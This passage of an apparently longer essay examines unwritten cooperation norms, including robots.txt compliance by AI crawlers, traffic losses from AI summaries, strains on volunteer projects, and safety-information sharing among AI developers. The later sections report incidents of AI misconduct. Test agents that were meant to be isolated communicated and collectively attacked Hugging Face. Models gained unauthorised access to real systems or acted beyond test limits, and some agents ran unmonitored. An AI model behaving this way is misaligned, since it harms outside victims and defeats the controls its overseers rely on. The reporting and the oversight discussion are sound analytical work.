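An outsider did far more harm to Szilard's plan to keep fission research secret than to the nuclear test pause. French bomb tests in the Sahara only slightly reduced what the superpowers gained by not testing. A French paper in *Nature* removed nearly all the benefit of Szilard's plan, because anyone could read it and the scientists who had kept quiet lost the credit. A secrecy pact therefore needs almost everyone from the start, while a pact of restraint can survive a weak outsider for years, though probably not a strong one. The same would apply to the slowdown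 that AI developers discussed in 2026.

Both sets of written terms were narrower than the customs they replaced. The Framework covers only some flu viruses, and the treaty covered only tests that are hard to hide. In each case the negotiators wrote down what the old understanding had left vague and dropped what they could not agree on. GM could not do the same, because a contract can't specify how much effort a supplier should put into solving a problem that nobody has foreseen.

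## Measurements of access to web content and volunteer work

For about thirty years, the web's bargain over access to data was unwritten, like the one between GM and its suppliers. Search engines sent readers to sites, which could show them advertisements or persuade them to subscribe, and volunteers got an audience and credit. In July 2026, Lee and Becker summed up the deal in *Your site, your rules* as "we crawl you, and you get referrals" and declared it over. Both work for Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web's domains and makes money by helping sites control automated visitors, so their claim needs checking against other people's measurements.

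### How robots.txt works

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Before reading a site, a compliant crawler fetches its robots.txt file, which contains groups of rules. Each group names a crawler, or uses an asterisk to cover all the others, and lists the paths that it may or may not read. A crawler named in the file follows its own group and ignores the general one. If two rules conflict, the crawler follows the one that matches more of the page's address. A newspaper can therefore let Google's search crawler, Googlebot, read everything, keep OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, off the whole site, and bar all other crawlers from its archive. If a site has no robots.txt file, crawlers treat everything as open.

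The robots.txt format dates from 1994 and became a formal internet standard in 2022. The standard says that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", as Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*. The file works only if a crawler's operator identifies the crawler accurately and chooses to follow the rules.

Search engines had good reasons to follow robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) reports that the file kept crawlers from overloading servers and steered them away from useless pages, such as endless online calendars. Following it also gave sites less reason to build defences against crawlers. The payoff from defecting (T) was hardly larger than the payoff from mutual cooperation (R), because the pages a search engine gave up were mostly ones it didn't want, and it had to return soon for fresh ones.

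Publishers also gained from Google News, which lists headlines from many papers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, cite studies finding that Spanish publishers lost visitors when it was unavailable in Spain, and that publishers elsewhere lost visitors when it dropped Associated Press stories.

A company that collects training data has more to gain from ignoring the file than a search engine does, because the pages that sites most want to protect, such as news archives, are among the most useful to it. It also keeps its copies if a site later shuts it out, so both its T and its P are higher than a search engine's.

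### How many readers come back

Cloudflare counts how many pages each company's crawlers request for every visitor the company sends to a site. Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, collected the figures for mid-2026:

| Company | Pages requested per visitor sent | Visitors sent per 10,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 | about 2,000 |
| Perplexity | about 190 | about 53 |
| OpenAI | high hundreds | roughly 10 to 15 |
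| Anthropic | under 2,000 | more than 5 |

Anthropic's ratio of pages crawled to visitors referred was 286,000 to 1 in January 2025. It has since fallen sharply, though the latest drop came as the company split its crawling among several separately named crawlers. Visits from phone apps often don't show where the reader came from, which makes the ratios look worse than they are. Crawling for training sends back few if any readers, because chatbot answers usually don't link to the pages the model was trained on.

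A bad ratio doesn't prove that a site lost readers. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) tests this directly with a randomised experiment on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above or among its search results. In early 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks, and for some of them it removed the summaries without leaving a gap. Summaries came up in about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw them clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose summaries were hidden, so the summaries cut clicks by 38%. In searches without a summary, the two groups clicked equally often.

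The summaries didn't reduce clicks on advertisements, so Google seems to have lost little by sending fewer readers elsewhere. People without summaries were just as satisfied with their searches, which weakens the argument that a better service justifies the sites' losses. But the participants were people who take online surveys for money, and the extension worked only in Chrome on a desktop computer, so the results might differ on phones.

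Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan measured how Google's search summaries affected visits to Wikipedia. Google put summaries into ordinary American searches in May 2024 but not yet into German or French ones, so they compared about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with the German versions of the same articles, and a similar number with the French versions. Search visits to the average English article fell by about 16% between the months before the change and the rest of that year. The German articles lost about 11% without any summaries, which suggests that most of the English decline had other causes, such as the time of year. The remaining gap was about 5%, or 100 million visits a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole effect fell on American readers, it would be nearly 14% of their search visits. The gap would also include the effect of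 anything else that affected only English readers that year.

Reports from individual publishers are harder to interpret. A survey of premium publishers, cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), found that visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025 were down by a median of 10% from a year earlier. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. But that period began seven months before ChatGPT came out, and Zhao and Berman (2025) point out in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* that Google also changed how it ranks pages in August 2024. Two accounts also disagree about how much traffic a travel blog called The Planet D lost after the summaries arrived, with one giving 90% and the other half.

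### How many sites refuse

*Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre and colleagues, provides an early baseline from 14,000 web domains behind three public collections of training text. They used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's store of old web pages, to read each site's robots.txt month by month from 2016 to April 2024. The share of text from sites that completely barred at least one major AI crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to between 5% and 7% in April 2024. Among the largest and best-maintained sources, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, and among news sites in that group, from 3% to nearly 45%.

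The rise in restrictions began just after OpenAI and Google announced names that sites could use to refuse AI training. Some site owners may have objected earlier but had no simple way to say so. The totals count a site as closed even if it bars only one company. In the largest sources of one collection, sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 4.1% for Meta and 1.0% for Google's search crawler. Site owners seem to have barred the companies they had heard of, which gives companies a reason to keep their crawlers obscure.

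Later counts differ a lot because they cover different kinds of site. About 75% of the top newspaper publishers in Zhao and Berman's data blocked AI crawlers at some point from mid-2023. Of the 50 biggest news sites in a Press Gazette report, 34% blocked all 11 crawlers in the analysis and 14% blocked none. Zyte, which sells scraping tools, reports in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (2026) that nearly four in ten of the world's top sites are closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. Startups, whose websites exist to attract customers rather than to sell articles, rarely block AI crawlers. In October 2026 Mehri and colleagues, who sell tools for measuring visibility in AI answers, read the robots.txt files of 569 young software and finance companies. Only 18 blocked a training crawler and 3 blocked an AI search crawler.

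Some publishers have gone further and block every crawler they haven't approved, whereas sites used to admit crawlers unless they had a reason not to. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) reports that Reuters, Time and Dow Jones, which owns the Journal, started doing this in May 2026. The Journal's list of more than 60 approved crawlers includes three from OpenAI, which has a licence deal worth over $250 million with the Journal's parent company, News Corp. The practice is still rare, with about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers using it. A Reuters executive told Digiday that the robots.txt file isn't binding but "strengthens a message" to companies that want the content.

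Publishers that block AI crawlers may lose some of their own readers. Zhao and Berman compared publishers that blocked the crawlers with others that had not yet done so or never did. Total visits to the blocking sites fell by about 7% within six weeks. Some of that drop could be the missing crawlers, but visits from a panel of households fell by a similar amount, though with a wide margin of error. Publishers chose when to block, so sites that already expected to lose readers may have blocked sooner. Search Engine Journal reports that Reuters says it lost no traffic from blocking by default and reduced the cost of serving bots. Reuters sells much of its news to other media companies, so it probably depends less on visitors than most newspapers do.

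### Which crawlers obey

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, ran a controlled test at Duke University. They put different versions of robots.txt on a busy university site for two weeks each. One asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the next restricted most of them to a single folder, and the last told most of them to stay off the site. The table shows the share of each crawler's requests that complied.

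| Crawler | Wait 30 seconds | One folder only | Stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot (Amazon) | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |

The best-known training crawlers obeyed a complete ban, and ByteDance had never promised that its crawler would. Crawlers overall complied less as the rules got stricter, which fits the theory, since a crawler gives up more by obeying a stricter rule.

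A crawler can score low without acting in bad faith. Apple's guidance says that Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot if a robots.txt file doesn't mention Applebot, and the Duke file allowed Googlebot. Many crawlers check the file only occasionally, so some may have been following an old version. Others may have been impostors using a known crawler's name. The test also left out any crawler that made fewer than five requests under one of the versions, so it may have missed some that saw the ban and left.

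Data from publishers look worse. TollBit, which helps publishers charge bots for access, found that 30% of AI bots' page requests in the last quarter of 2025 violated robots.txt (Roush, 2026, *Reuters has started blocking AI bots*). In *AI bots ignored our “do not enter” sign* (Nakashima, 2026), the small Californian news service Bay City News describes turning to stronger blocking after crawlers ignored the file.

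### A crawler that hides its name

All these measurements are most reliable for crawlers that identify themselves. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using software that didn't identify itself, and a changing set of network addresses, to fetch pages from sites that had barred its crawler. Perplexity disputed this.

The boycott test shows why a disguise would be attractive. At a discount factor of 0.8, a boycott deters any breach worth up to 4 × q × s × v. Suppose access to the web is worth 10 a year to an AI company (v = 10), and sites that would shut out a rule-breaker provide a fifth of that value (s = 0.2). If the company's crawler uses its own name, q might be 0.9, which makes the limit 7.2. If it pretends to be an ordinary reader's browser, q might be 0.1, and the limit falls to 0.8. If a crawler that gets caught can also recover half of its loss by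 returning in a new disguise, the limit falls to 0.4.

Cloudflare keeps a list of verified bots, and Lee and Becker call the loss of that status across its network "a deterrent with teeth". That threat may deter a large company with a reputation to protect, but a crawler that never applied has no status to lose. British news publishers want a law against bots that hide their identity, and New York state has considered one, according to *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026). A law would add a penalty that doesn't depend on sites acting together, but someone would still have to identify the crawler.

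Sites can easily identify Googlebot, but few can do without it, because Google supplies roughly 88% of the visitors that search engines and similar services send. Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI products. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that, from 15 September, customers who blocked AI training would automatically block Googlebot and the crawlers of Apple and Microsoft too. It later dropped the plan, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block training, but fewer than 1% block search. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) introduces a new setting that adds a no-training request to robots.txt, allows those three companies' crawlers, and blocks the others that collect pages for training.

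Google, Apple and Microsoft can still copy a page when a site asks them not to train on it, and the site has to trust them to comply. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple honour these requests and that Microsoft's support is still to come. It is hard to say how much Cloudflare's threat achieved, since Google had let sites opt out of some AI uses since 2023. A no-training request also doesn't address the main complaint, which is about lost readers, because Google builds its summaries from the search index.

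### Harm to the Internet Archive

The Internet Archive is a non-profit library that keeps copies of web pages for anyone to look up. It took no part in the dispute between publishers and AI companies, but AI companies have taken training data from its collection, so they may still get a newspaper's articles there even if the newspaper blocks their crawlers. By May 2026, more than 340 local news outlets were limiting the Archive's access, according to a Nieman Lab article that Deck cites.

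Blocking the Internet Archive is a reasonable precaution for a newspaper, but it harms an organization that broke no bargain. Local papers often close, and the Archive may hold the only public copy of their work. Researchers also rely on its old copies. Longpre and colleagues needed them to measure the refusals, as did the Reuters Institute when it counted the news sites in ten countries that blocked AI crawlers in 2023. If sites keep blocking the Archive, it will become harder to check who broke the old bargain and when.

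### Stack Overflow

Cooperation that depends on volunteers can weaken even when every crawler obeys the rules. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer one another's questions for free, and the answers stay online for others to read. People who ask a chatbot instead break no promise, but they leave the volunteers with fewer questions to answer, fewer readers and less recognition.

The number of questions on Stack Overflow was already declining before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Common questions already had answers, and newcomers complained about strict moderators. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) tries to separate ChatGPT's effect from these trends by comparing Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because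 ChatGPT was then weak at mathematics. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to the others. Experienced users cut back about as much as beginners, so the loss wasn't limited to easy questions.

In *The Consequences of Generative AI for Online Knowledge Communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found a similar decline on Stack Overflow but none in comparable programming groups on Reddit. They suggested that social ties kept people on Reddit, which is plausible because a chatbot can replace an answer more easily than a conversation. But Reddit also has the advantage that Google's AI summaries often link to it, following a data-sharing agreement between the two companies. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which comments on Reddit rose after the summaries were introduced.

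The AI companies also benefited from the old exchange, because their models learned from the answers. Models will have fewer public questions and answers to learn from about a programming tool released next year. Each company bears only part of that future loss, so none has much reason to pay to keep the site busy.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's writers allow anyone to reuse their work if the reuser gives credit and shares any changes on the same terms, so copying the text is not a breach. But volunteers might lose readers, some of whom become writers or donors.

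In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views over the previous few months were about 8% below the same months of 2024. The decline became visible after it improved its method for spotting bots that pass as people. The foundation blamed both AI answers and people, particularly younger ones, looking for information in social media videos. The comparison across languages puts the effect of Google's summaries in 2024 at about 5% of search visits, but we can't subtract one figure from the other because they cover different years and readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite Lyu and colleagues (2025), who found that popular articles whose content resembled ChatGPT's answers lost more readers than others after ChatGPT came out. Their evidence that people edited less was weaker.

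The Wikimedia Foundation reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth it used for images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of bots. Bots made about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive requests. Human readers tend to request the same popular pages, which Wikipedia stores in data centres near them, while crawlers also request obscure pages, which have to come from its main servers at greater expense. Donors pay for this traffic, which helps AI companies provide services that readers use instead of Wikipedia.

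### Open-source maintainers

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change. The volunteers who maintain it have traditionally welcomed bug reports and fixes from strangers. A good report took hours to write, so people seldom sent one unless they were serious.

AI made it easy to write something that looks like a good report. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into billions of devices, paid rewards for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, closed the scheme at the end of January 2026. He wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that more than 15% of reports had once described a real flaw, but under 5% did from 2025 on. At those rates, maintainers went from reading about seven reports for each real flaw to reading at least twenty.

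Suppose a reward is $500 and a careless report has a 1% chance of winning it. The report is worth $5 on average to the sender, which is enough to justify two minutes of work but not hours. The maintainers can usually spot a bad report, but only after spending time reading it, and they can do little to a stranger who may come back with a new account. Removing the reward takes away the incentive to send careless reports for people who only want the money. It also removes an incentive for serious researchers, whom AI could have helped to find real flaws.

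Other projects have stopped accepting outside code as well. In January 2026 the makers of tldraw, a drawing tool whose code is public, began automatically closing changes that outsiders submitted. Steve Ruiz, its founder, argued that when writing the code is the easy part, a maintainer has little reason to want others to write it. This is closer to fading than to cheating. The maintainers' P rose because they could get the same code from an AI tool, and honest newcomers lost a common way to learn the trade and earn a reputation.

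### Licences, fees and standards

Large publishers can replace income from visitors with licence fees, as News Corp did with its licence to OpenAI. Such deals are hard to trace from outside. FT Strategies compared known deals with publishers' robots.txt files on 14 July 2026. Time and The Wall Street Journal allowed OpenAI's crawlers, but El País barred Perplexity's crawler even though El País's owner had a partnership with Perplexity. A contract may cover only an archive, certain titles or live news, so a robots.txt entry doesn't reliably show whether two companies are cooperating.

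Since July 2025, Cloudflare has been testing a way for websites to charge crawlers for each page. When a crawler requests a page, the site can respond with a price and require payment. A year later, Cloudflare began experimenting with payment each time a publisher's content appears in an AI answer, because the number of fetches is a poor measure of what the content is worth. Chowdhury uses $0.002 a page as an example price for training. At that price, a local paper would earn $10 if a crawler read its 5,000 articles once. Charging could also weaken any sense of obligation among AI companies, as the day-care fine may have done among parents.

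Engineers are working on better ways to state and check terms. One draft standard lets a site say that it accepts search but not training, though its working group has ruled out any enforcement. Another, Web Bot Auth, has a crawler sign each request with a cryptographic key so that others can't impersonate it. Because nobody can make a crawler sign, this helps honest crawlers more than it restrains dishonest ones. Chowdhury would combine the two with a price list and signed receipts, and would let signed crawlers reach pages that anonymous ones can't, which would make a good reputation more valuable. He accepts that no protocol can control what a company does with a page after obtaining it.

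Competition authorities could make it easier for publishers to refuse the use of their content in AI summaries. Regulators in the European Union and Britain have been examining Google's AI Overviews, and the British authority has suggested letting publishers opt out. If publishers could do so without disappearing from search results, many more might refuse, and Google would then have a reason to offer them something. Written terms for AI could develop as they did for flu samples, after enough suppliers had withheld their samples.

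### The case for open access

AI companies argue that they read the public web just as search engines always have. Copyright protects how an author expresses something but not the facts, and people are free to learn from what they read. The companies' lawyers say training is fair use, an American rule that allows some copying without permission, particularly when the copier makes something new that doesn't replace the original. Google adds that its summaries make searching easier and send people to useful pages.

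The public also has an interest in openness. If every company had to negotiate with every site, only the richest could build models, and university researchers would be priced out. Longpre and colleagues warned that new restrictions also affect non-commercial AI and academic research. Some automated tools visit a site because one person asked for something, which is more like browsing than copying. Crawling of this kind grew more than fifteenfold in 2025, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). In August 2026 an American appeals court lifted an order that a retailer had won against a shopping agent that worked inside its users' accounts without identifying itself.

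The argument is strongest for training, because a model that learns grammar from a newspaper doesn't compete with it for readers. It is weakest for summaries, because a summary that answers a reader's question often does compete, as Agarwal and Sen's experiment suggests.

American courts have so far looked mainly at training. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that two judges in California found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, though one said that such copying will often be illegal. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool was not fair use. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use remains open. Anthropic separately agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated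 books. The combined lawsuits of authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance, a group that supports wide access to authors' work.

These rulings affect the bargain even for sites that never sue, because they determine what an AI company can have without a deal. If training without permission is legal, the company's P stays high and a publisher has little to sell except fresh articles, convenience and freedom from lawsuits. If it's illegal, P falls and a licence becomes worth paying for. Neither result would bring back readers who are satisfied with a summary, unless the courts also treat summaries as a substitute for the original pages.

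### Who is left out

A company with famous newspapers and lawyers can sell a licence for $250 million. A small paper can't negotiate with dozens of AI companies, and its articles add little to any one model, so refusing access gives it no leverage. Small publishers could bargain together or let a company like Cloudflare bargain for them, but in the second case the terms would depend on that company's interests.

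Volunteers have even less to bargain with. Stack Overflow's owner can license its archive, but the people who wrote the answers don't share in the fee. Wikipedia's terms already allow reuse, so its writers can ask for credit and help with server costs but can't easily withhold the text. Archives and researchers aren't part of the exchange, but the rules that keep out AI companies often keep them out too.

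Readers may also be worse off. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared news sites and found that reputable ones restrict AI crawlers far more often than sites known for misinformation. An AI company that obeyed every robots.txt file and paid for no content would therefore have a worse selection of news than one that ignored the rules.

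## How AI developers share safety information

AI developers that expect safety warnings from one another can't easily tell when a rival has withheld one, because they have no record to check. A newspaper that bars a crawler, by contrast, can look in its server logs to see whether the crawler came back.

### What a sharer gains and risks

The Frontier Model Forum says the agreement its members signed in March 2025 covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Vulnerabilities are flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Threats are attempts to steal or manipulate a model. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, hacking, or working for long periods without human direction. Developers also share testing methods and accounts of things that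 went wrong.

A developer that shares a finding hopes to get warnings back. It also has a direct interest in its rivals' safety, because an accident at one company can bring new laws and public anger down on all of them. But a warning can give away trade secrets, supply evidence for a lawsuit or lead to bad headlines, and it saves a rival the work of finding the problem itself. How much it gives away depends on the kind of finding:

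| Finding | What rivals can do with it | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak | Block it in their own models | Little, apart from some embarrassment |
| An attacker's methods | Block the same attacker | Little |
| A test for a dangerous ability | Run it on their own models | What the developer is worried about |
| A dangerous ability in a new model | Prepare for it | That the ability is within reach, and perhaps how to get there |
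| An incident | Look for the same failure | Security gaps, training methods, evidence for a lawsuit |

A developer that warns its rivals about a new ability also tells them that the ability is possible, much as the French physicists told everyone that a chain reaction was possible when they published their neutron count in 1939. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, faced this problem when it measured how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The result matters for safety because AI that improves itself quickly could get ahead of the people controlling it, but competitors would also want to know it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk but leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted that evidence and described the cuts as "aimed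 at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

As a rough illustration, suppose each of the Forum's six members finds one problem a season, and a warning benefits every other member by 2 and harms its sender by 3. If everyone shares, each member gains 10 from the other five and loses 3, a net gain of 7 a season. A member that hides its finding avoids the loss of 3 that season. If the others notice, with probability q, and stop sending it warnings, it loses 7 in every later season, worth 28 at a discount factor of 0.8. Sharing is therefore worthwhile as long as q is at least 3/28, or about 0.11. Now suppose a warning harms its sender by 8 because it also reveals capabilities. The net gain from sharing falls to 2 a season and the future loss to 8, so a member will share only if the others are certain to notice when it doesn't.

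The bargain also weakens if one member gets so good at finding flaws that each outside warning is worth only 1 to it. Its net gain is then 2, and q must be at least 0.375 even if the member still loses 3 by sharing.

All of this assumes that the other developers would cut off a member that held back information. They may not want to, because a developer that never hears about a jailbreak may release a model with that flaw, which would harm the public and the whole industry. The WHO could not risk cutting off Indonesia for a similar reason.

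### The retreat from open publication

AI companies used to share much of what they knew by publishing it. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, comes from a 2017 paper by Google researchers, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) broke with this custom by leaving out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

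Google also began restricting the research it published. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, had told staff that February to hold back papers until the company had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, was delaying papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategic. One person told the newspaper that the laboratory had also blocked a paper on flaws in ChatGPT because publishing it might look like retaliation against OpenAI. Someone close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said its researchers gave other companies time to fix a flaw before publishing.

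Open publication had brought companies credit and helped them hire researchers, but it put them at a much greater commercial disadvantage once a rival could turn a paper into a product with millions of users. No one had signed an agreement, so it is hard to call either company's retreat a breach, and each could cite the other's retreat to justify its own.

AI developers had publicly promised governments some openness about new models. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the model's safety report came late (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). They made the accusation in an open letter, which the campaign group PauseAI published, but they had no penalty to impose.

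### Private channels and mutual tests

A private channel lets a company warn the people who can fix a flaw without telling everyone else. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models, the Frontier Model Forum arranged for their counterparts at other firms to hear about them. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. Outsiders can't verify this. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a member that withholds information faces any consequences. It also suggests that company lawyers would more readily approve sending risky research to a few rivals than to the world.

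In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing ways to detect Chinese companies copying their models by sending the models large numbers of questions, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, an article that credits Bloomberg. This information is easy to share because the copying hurts all three companies, and a warning about it does little to help one of them overtake another. So their cooperation is weak evidence that they would share a finding that could help a competitor overtake them.

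In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved about as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In one test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

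OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged like for like, and neither had to go first. Each tested models that the other had already released, so neither had to reveal an ability that its customers had not seen. The two were also in a commercial dispute. Wired reported on 1 August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms of service, but that it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. Linking several dealings can strengthen a weak one, as it did for the ranchers, but here keeping them separate protected the safety tests from the commercial dispute.

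### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test with AI agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack quiet for long, since the victim was another company. Its disclosures at Black Hat, a security conference, are more telling because they covered earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure, which outsiders would have had trouble discovering.

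OpenAI also let two METR staff and one from the non-profit Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days between 29 July and 16 August. It invited them back twice, the second time to give them a fuller set of records after they had pointed out gaps. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent and about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs. Because there was so much text, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable.

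OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and its own inquiry and planned fixes were out of scope. It could redact any non-public information except the broad terms of the arrangement. METR's private report to OpenAI contained over 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. According to METR's account in The Decoder, a full investigation would also examine whether particular training runs had taught the agents to behave this way and whether the developer's fixes would work, and it could take months.

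METR's investigators write in a footnote to their report that it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this concern affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs another invitation has a reason to be gentle.

On 30 July Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but the search had missed some. Anthropic noticed this only in August, while assembling material for METR, so the outside review helped before METR had read anything. The missed transcripts revealed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of 481 million transcripts, which found nothing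 else as serious.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, revealed that the company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, which would put the start in about August, soon after the Hugging Face break-in. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that Lehane compared the collaboration to that of airlines, which have cooperated on safety for decades while competing for passengers. Lehane also thought safety was too important to wait for an exemption from competition law.

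The order of events fits the reciprocity norm, with one company's openness prompting another's. But any developer could see that journalists and politicians would soon ask about its own agents, so it had reason to search its records anyway. In early September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to Britain's AI minister, cited the July incident and asked for an update.

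### Does disclosure put off the next one?

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The complaint is about the safeguards, so OpenAI might have faced the same case if it had said nothing. But a state can sue only over what it knows about, and it can learn a lot from a company's own account.

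Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company $10 million in legal fees and lost business, and that getting caught after hiding it costs $40 million. Hiding is cheaper if the chance of getting caught is below one in four. The chance is much higher than that when there is an outside victim like Hugging Face. If an agent misbehaves on the company's own computers and only a few employees know, the chance may be nearer one in twenty, and the penalty for hiding would have to exceed $200 million for disclosure to be cheaper.

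Lehane's comparison with airlines leaves out the legal protection that helps airlines share. In the United States, people who sue over a crash cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, though they can gather their own. Pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to a confidential NASA program can usually avoid a penalty. AI developers have no equivalent, and in a May 2026 brief the Frontier Model Forum asked for clearer protections to encourage sharing. Such protections make disclosure less risky without excusing the carelessness that caused the accident.

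A developer can also report the facts of an incident honestly but slant its account of the causes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the company's incidents partly on poor security and partly on the models, which had reasoned their way into harmful actions to finish a narrow task. A letter from the company to Congress had blamed the misconfigured test and played down any fault in the models' goals. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) recounts that Anthropic later retreated from the letter and that Amodei accepted it could have been handled better.

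Anthropic was still disclosing safety problems that summer, despite the disadvantages of doing so. Its August risk report revealed that one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's summary. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credited the company with volunteering alarming facts, including that some agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. These disclosures came before California sued, and it is too early to know how the lawsuit will affect what the company shares.

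Anthropic's dealings with the UK AI Security Institute, which tests new models for the British government, got worse. On 4 August the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its tests. A month later Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times's finding that no developer had done this with a major model before. Anthropic gave no reason, and nothing public connects its decision to the institute's report. British officials feared instead that American developers were turning protectionist. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) adds that in the same week Anthropic promised wide-ranging access to the outside group that had investigated OpenAI.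 So the company was still open to outside scrutiny, but it was choosing who carried it out.

### An older norm for software flaws

For decades, security researchers and software makers have had a bargain about disclosing flaws. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and keeps quiet while the maker prepares a fix. In return, the maker fixes the flaw, credits the finder and doesn't sue. Because some makers used to ignore such reports, finders set a deadline, after which they publish anyway. Since 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has given makers 90 days. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk. Project Zero argued that makers would stop taking its deadlines seriously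 if it made exceptions.

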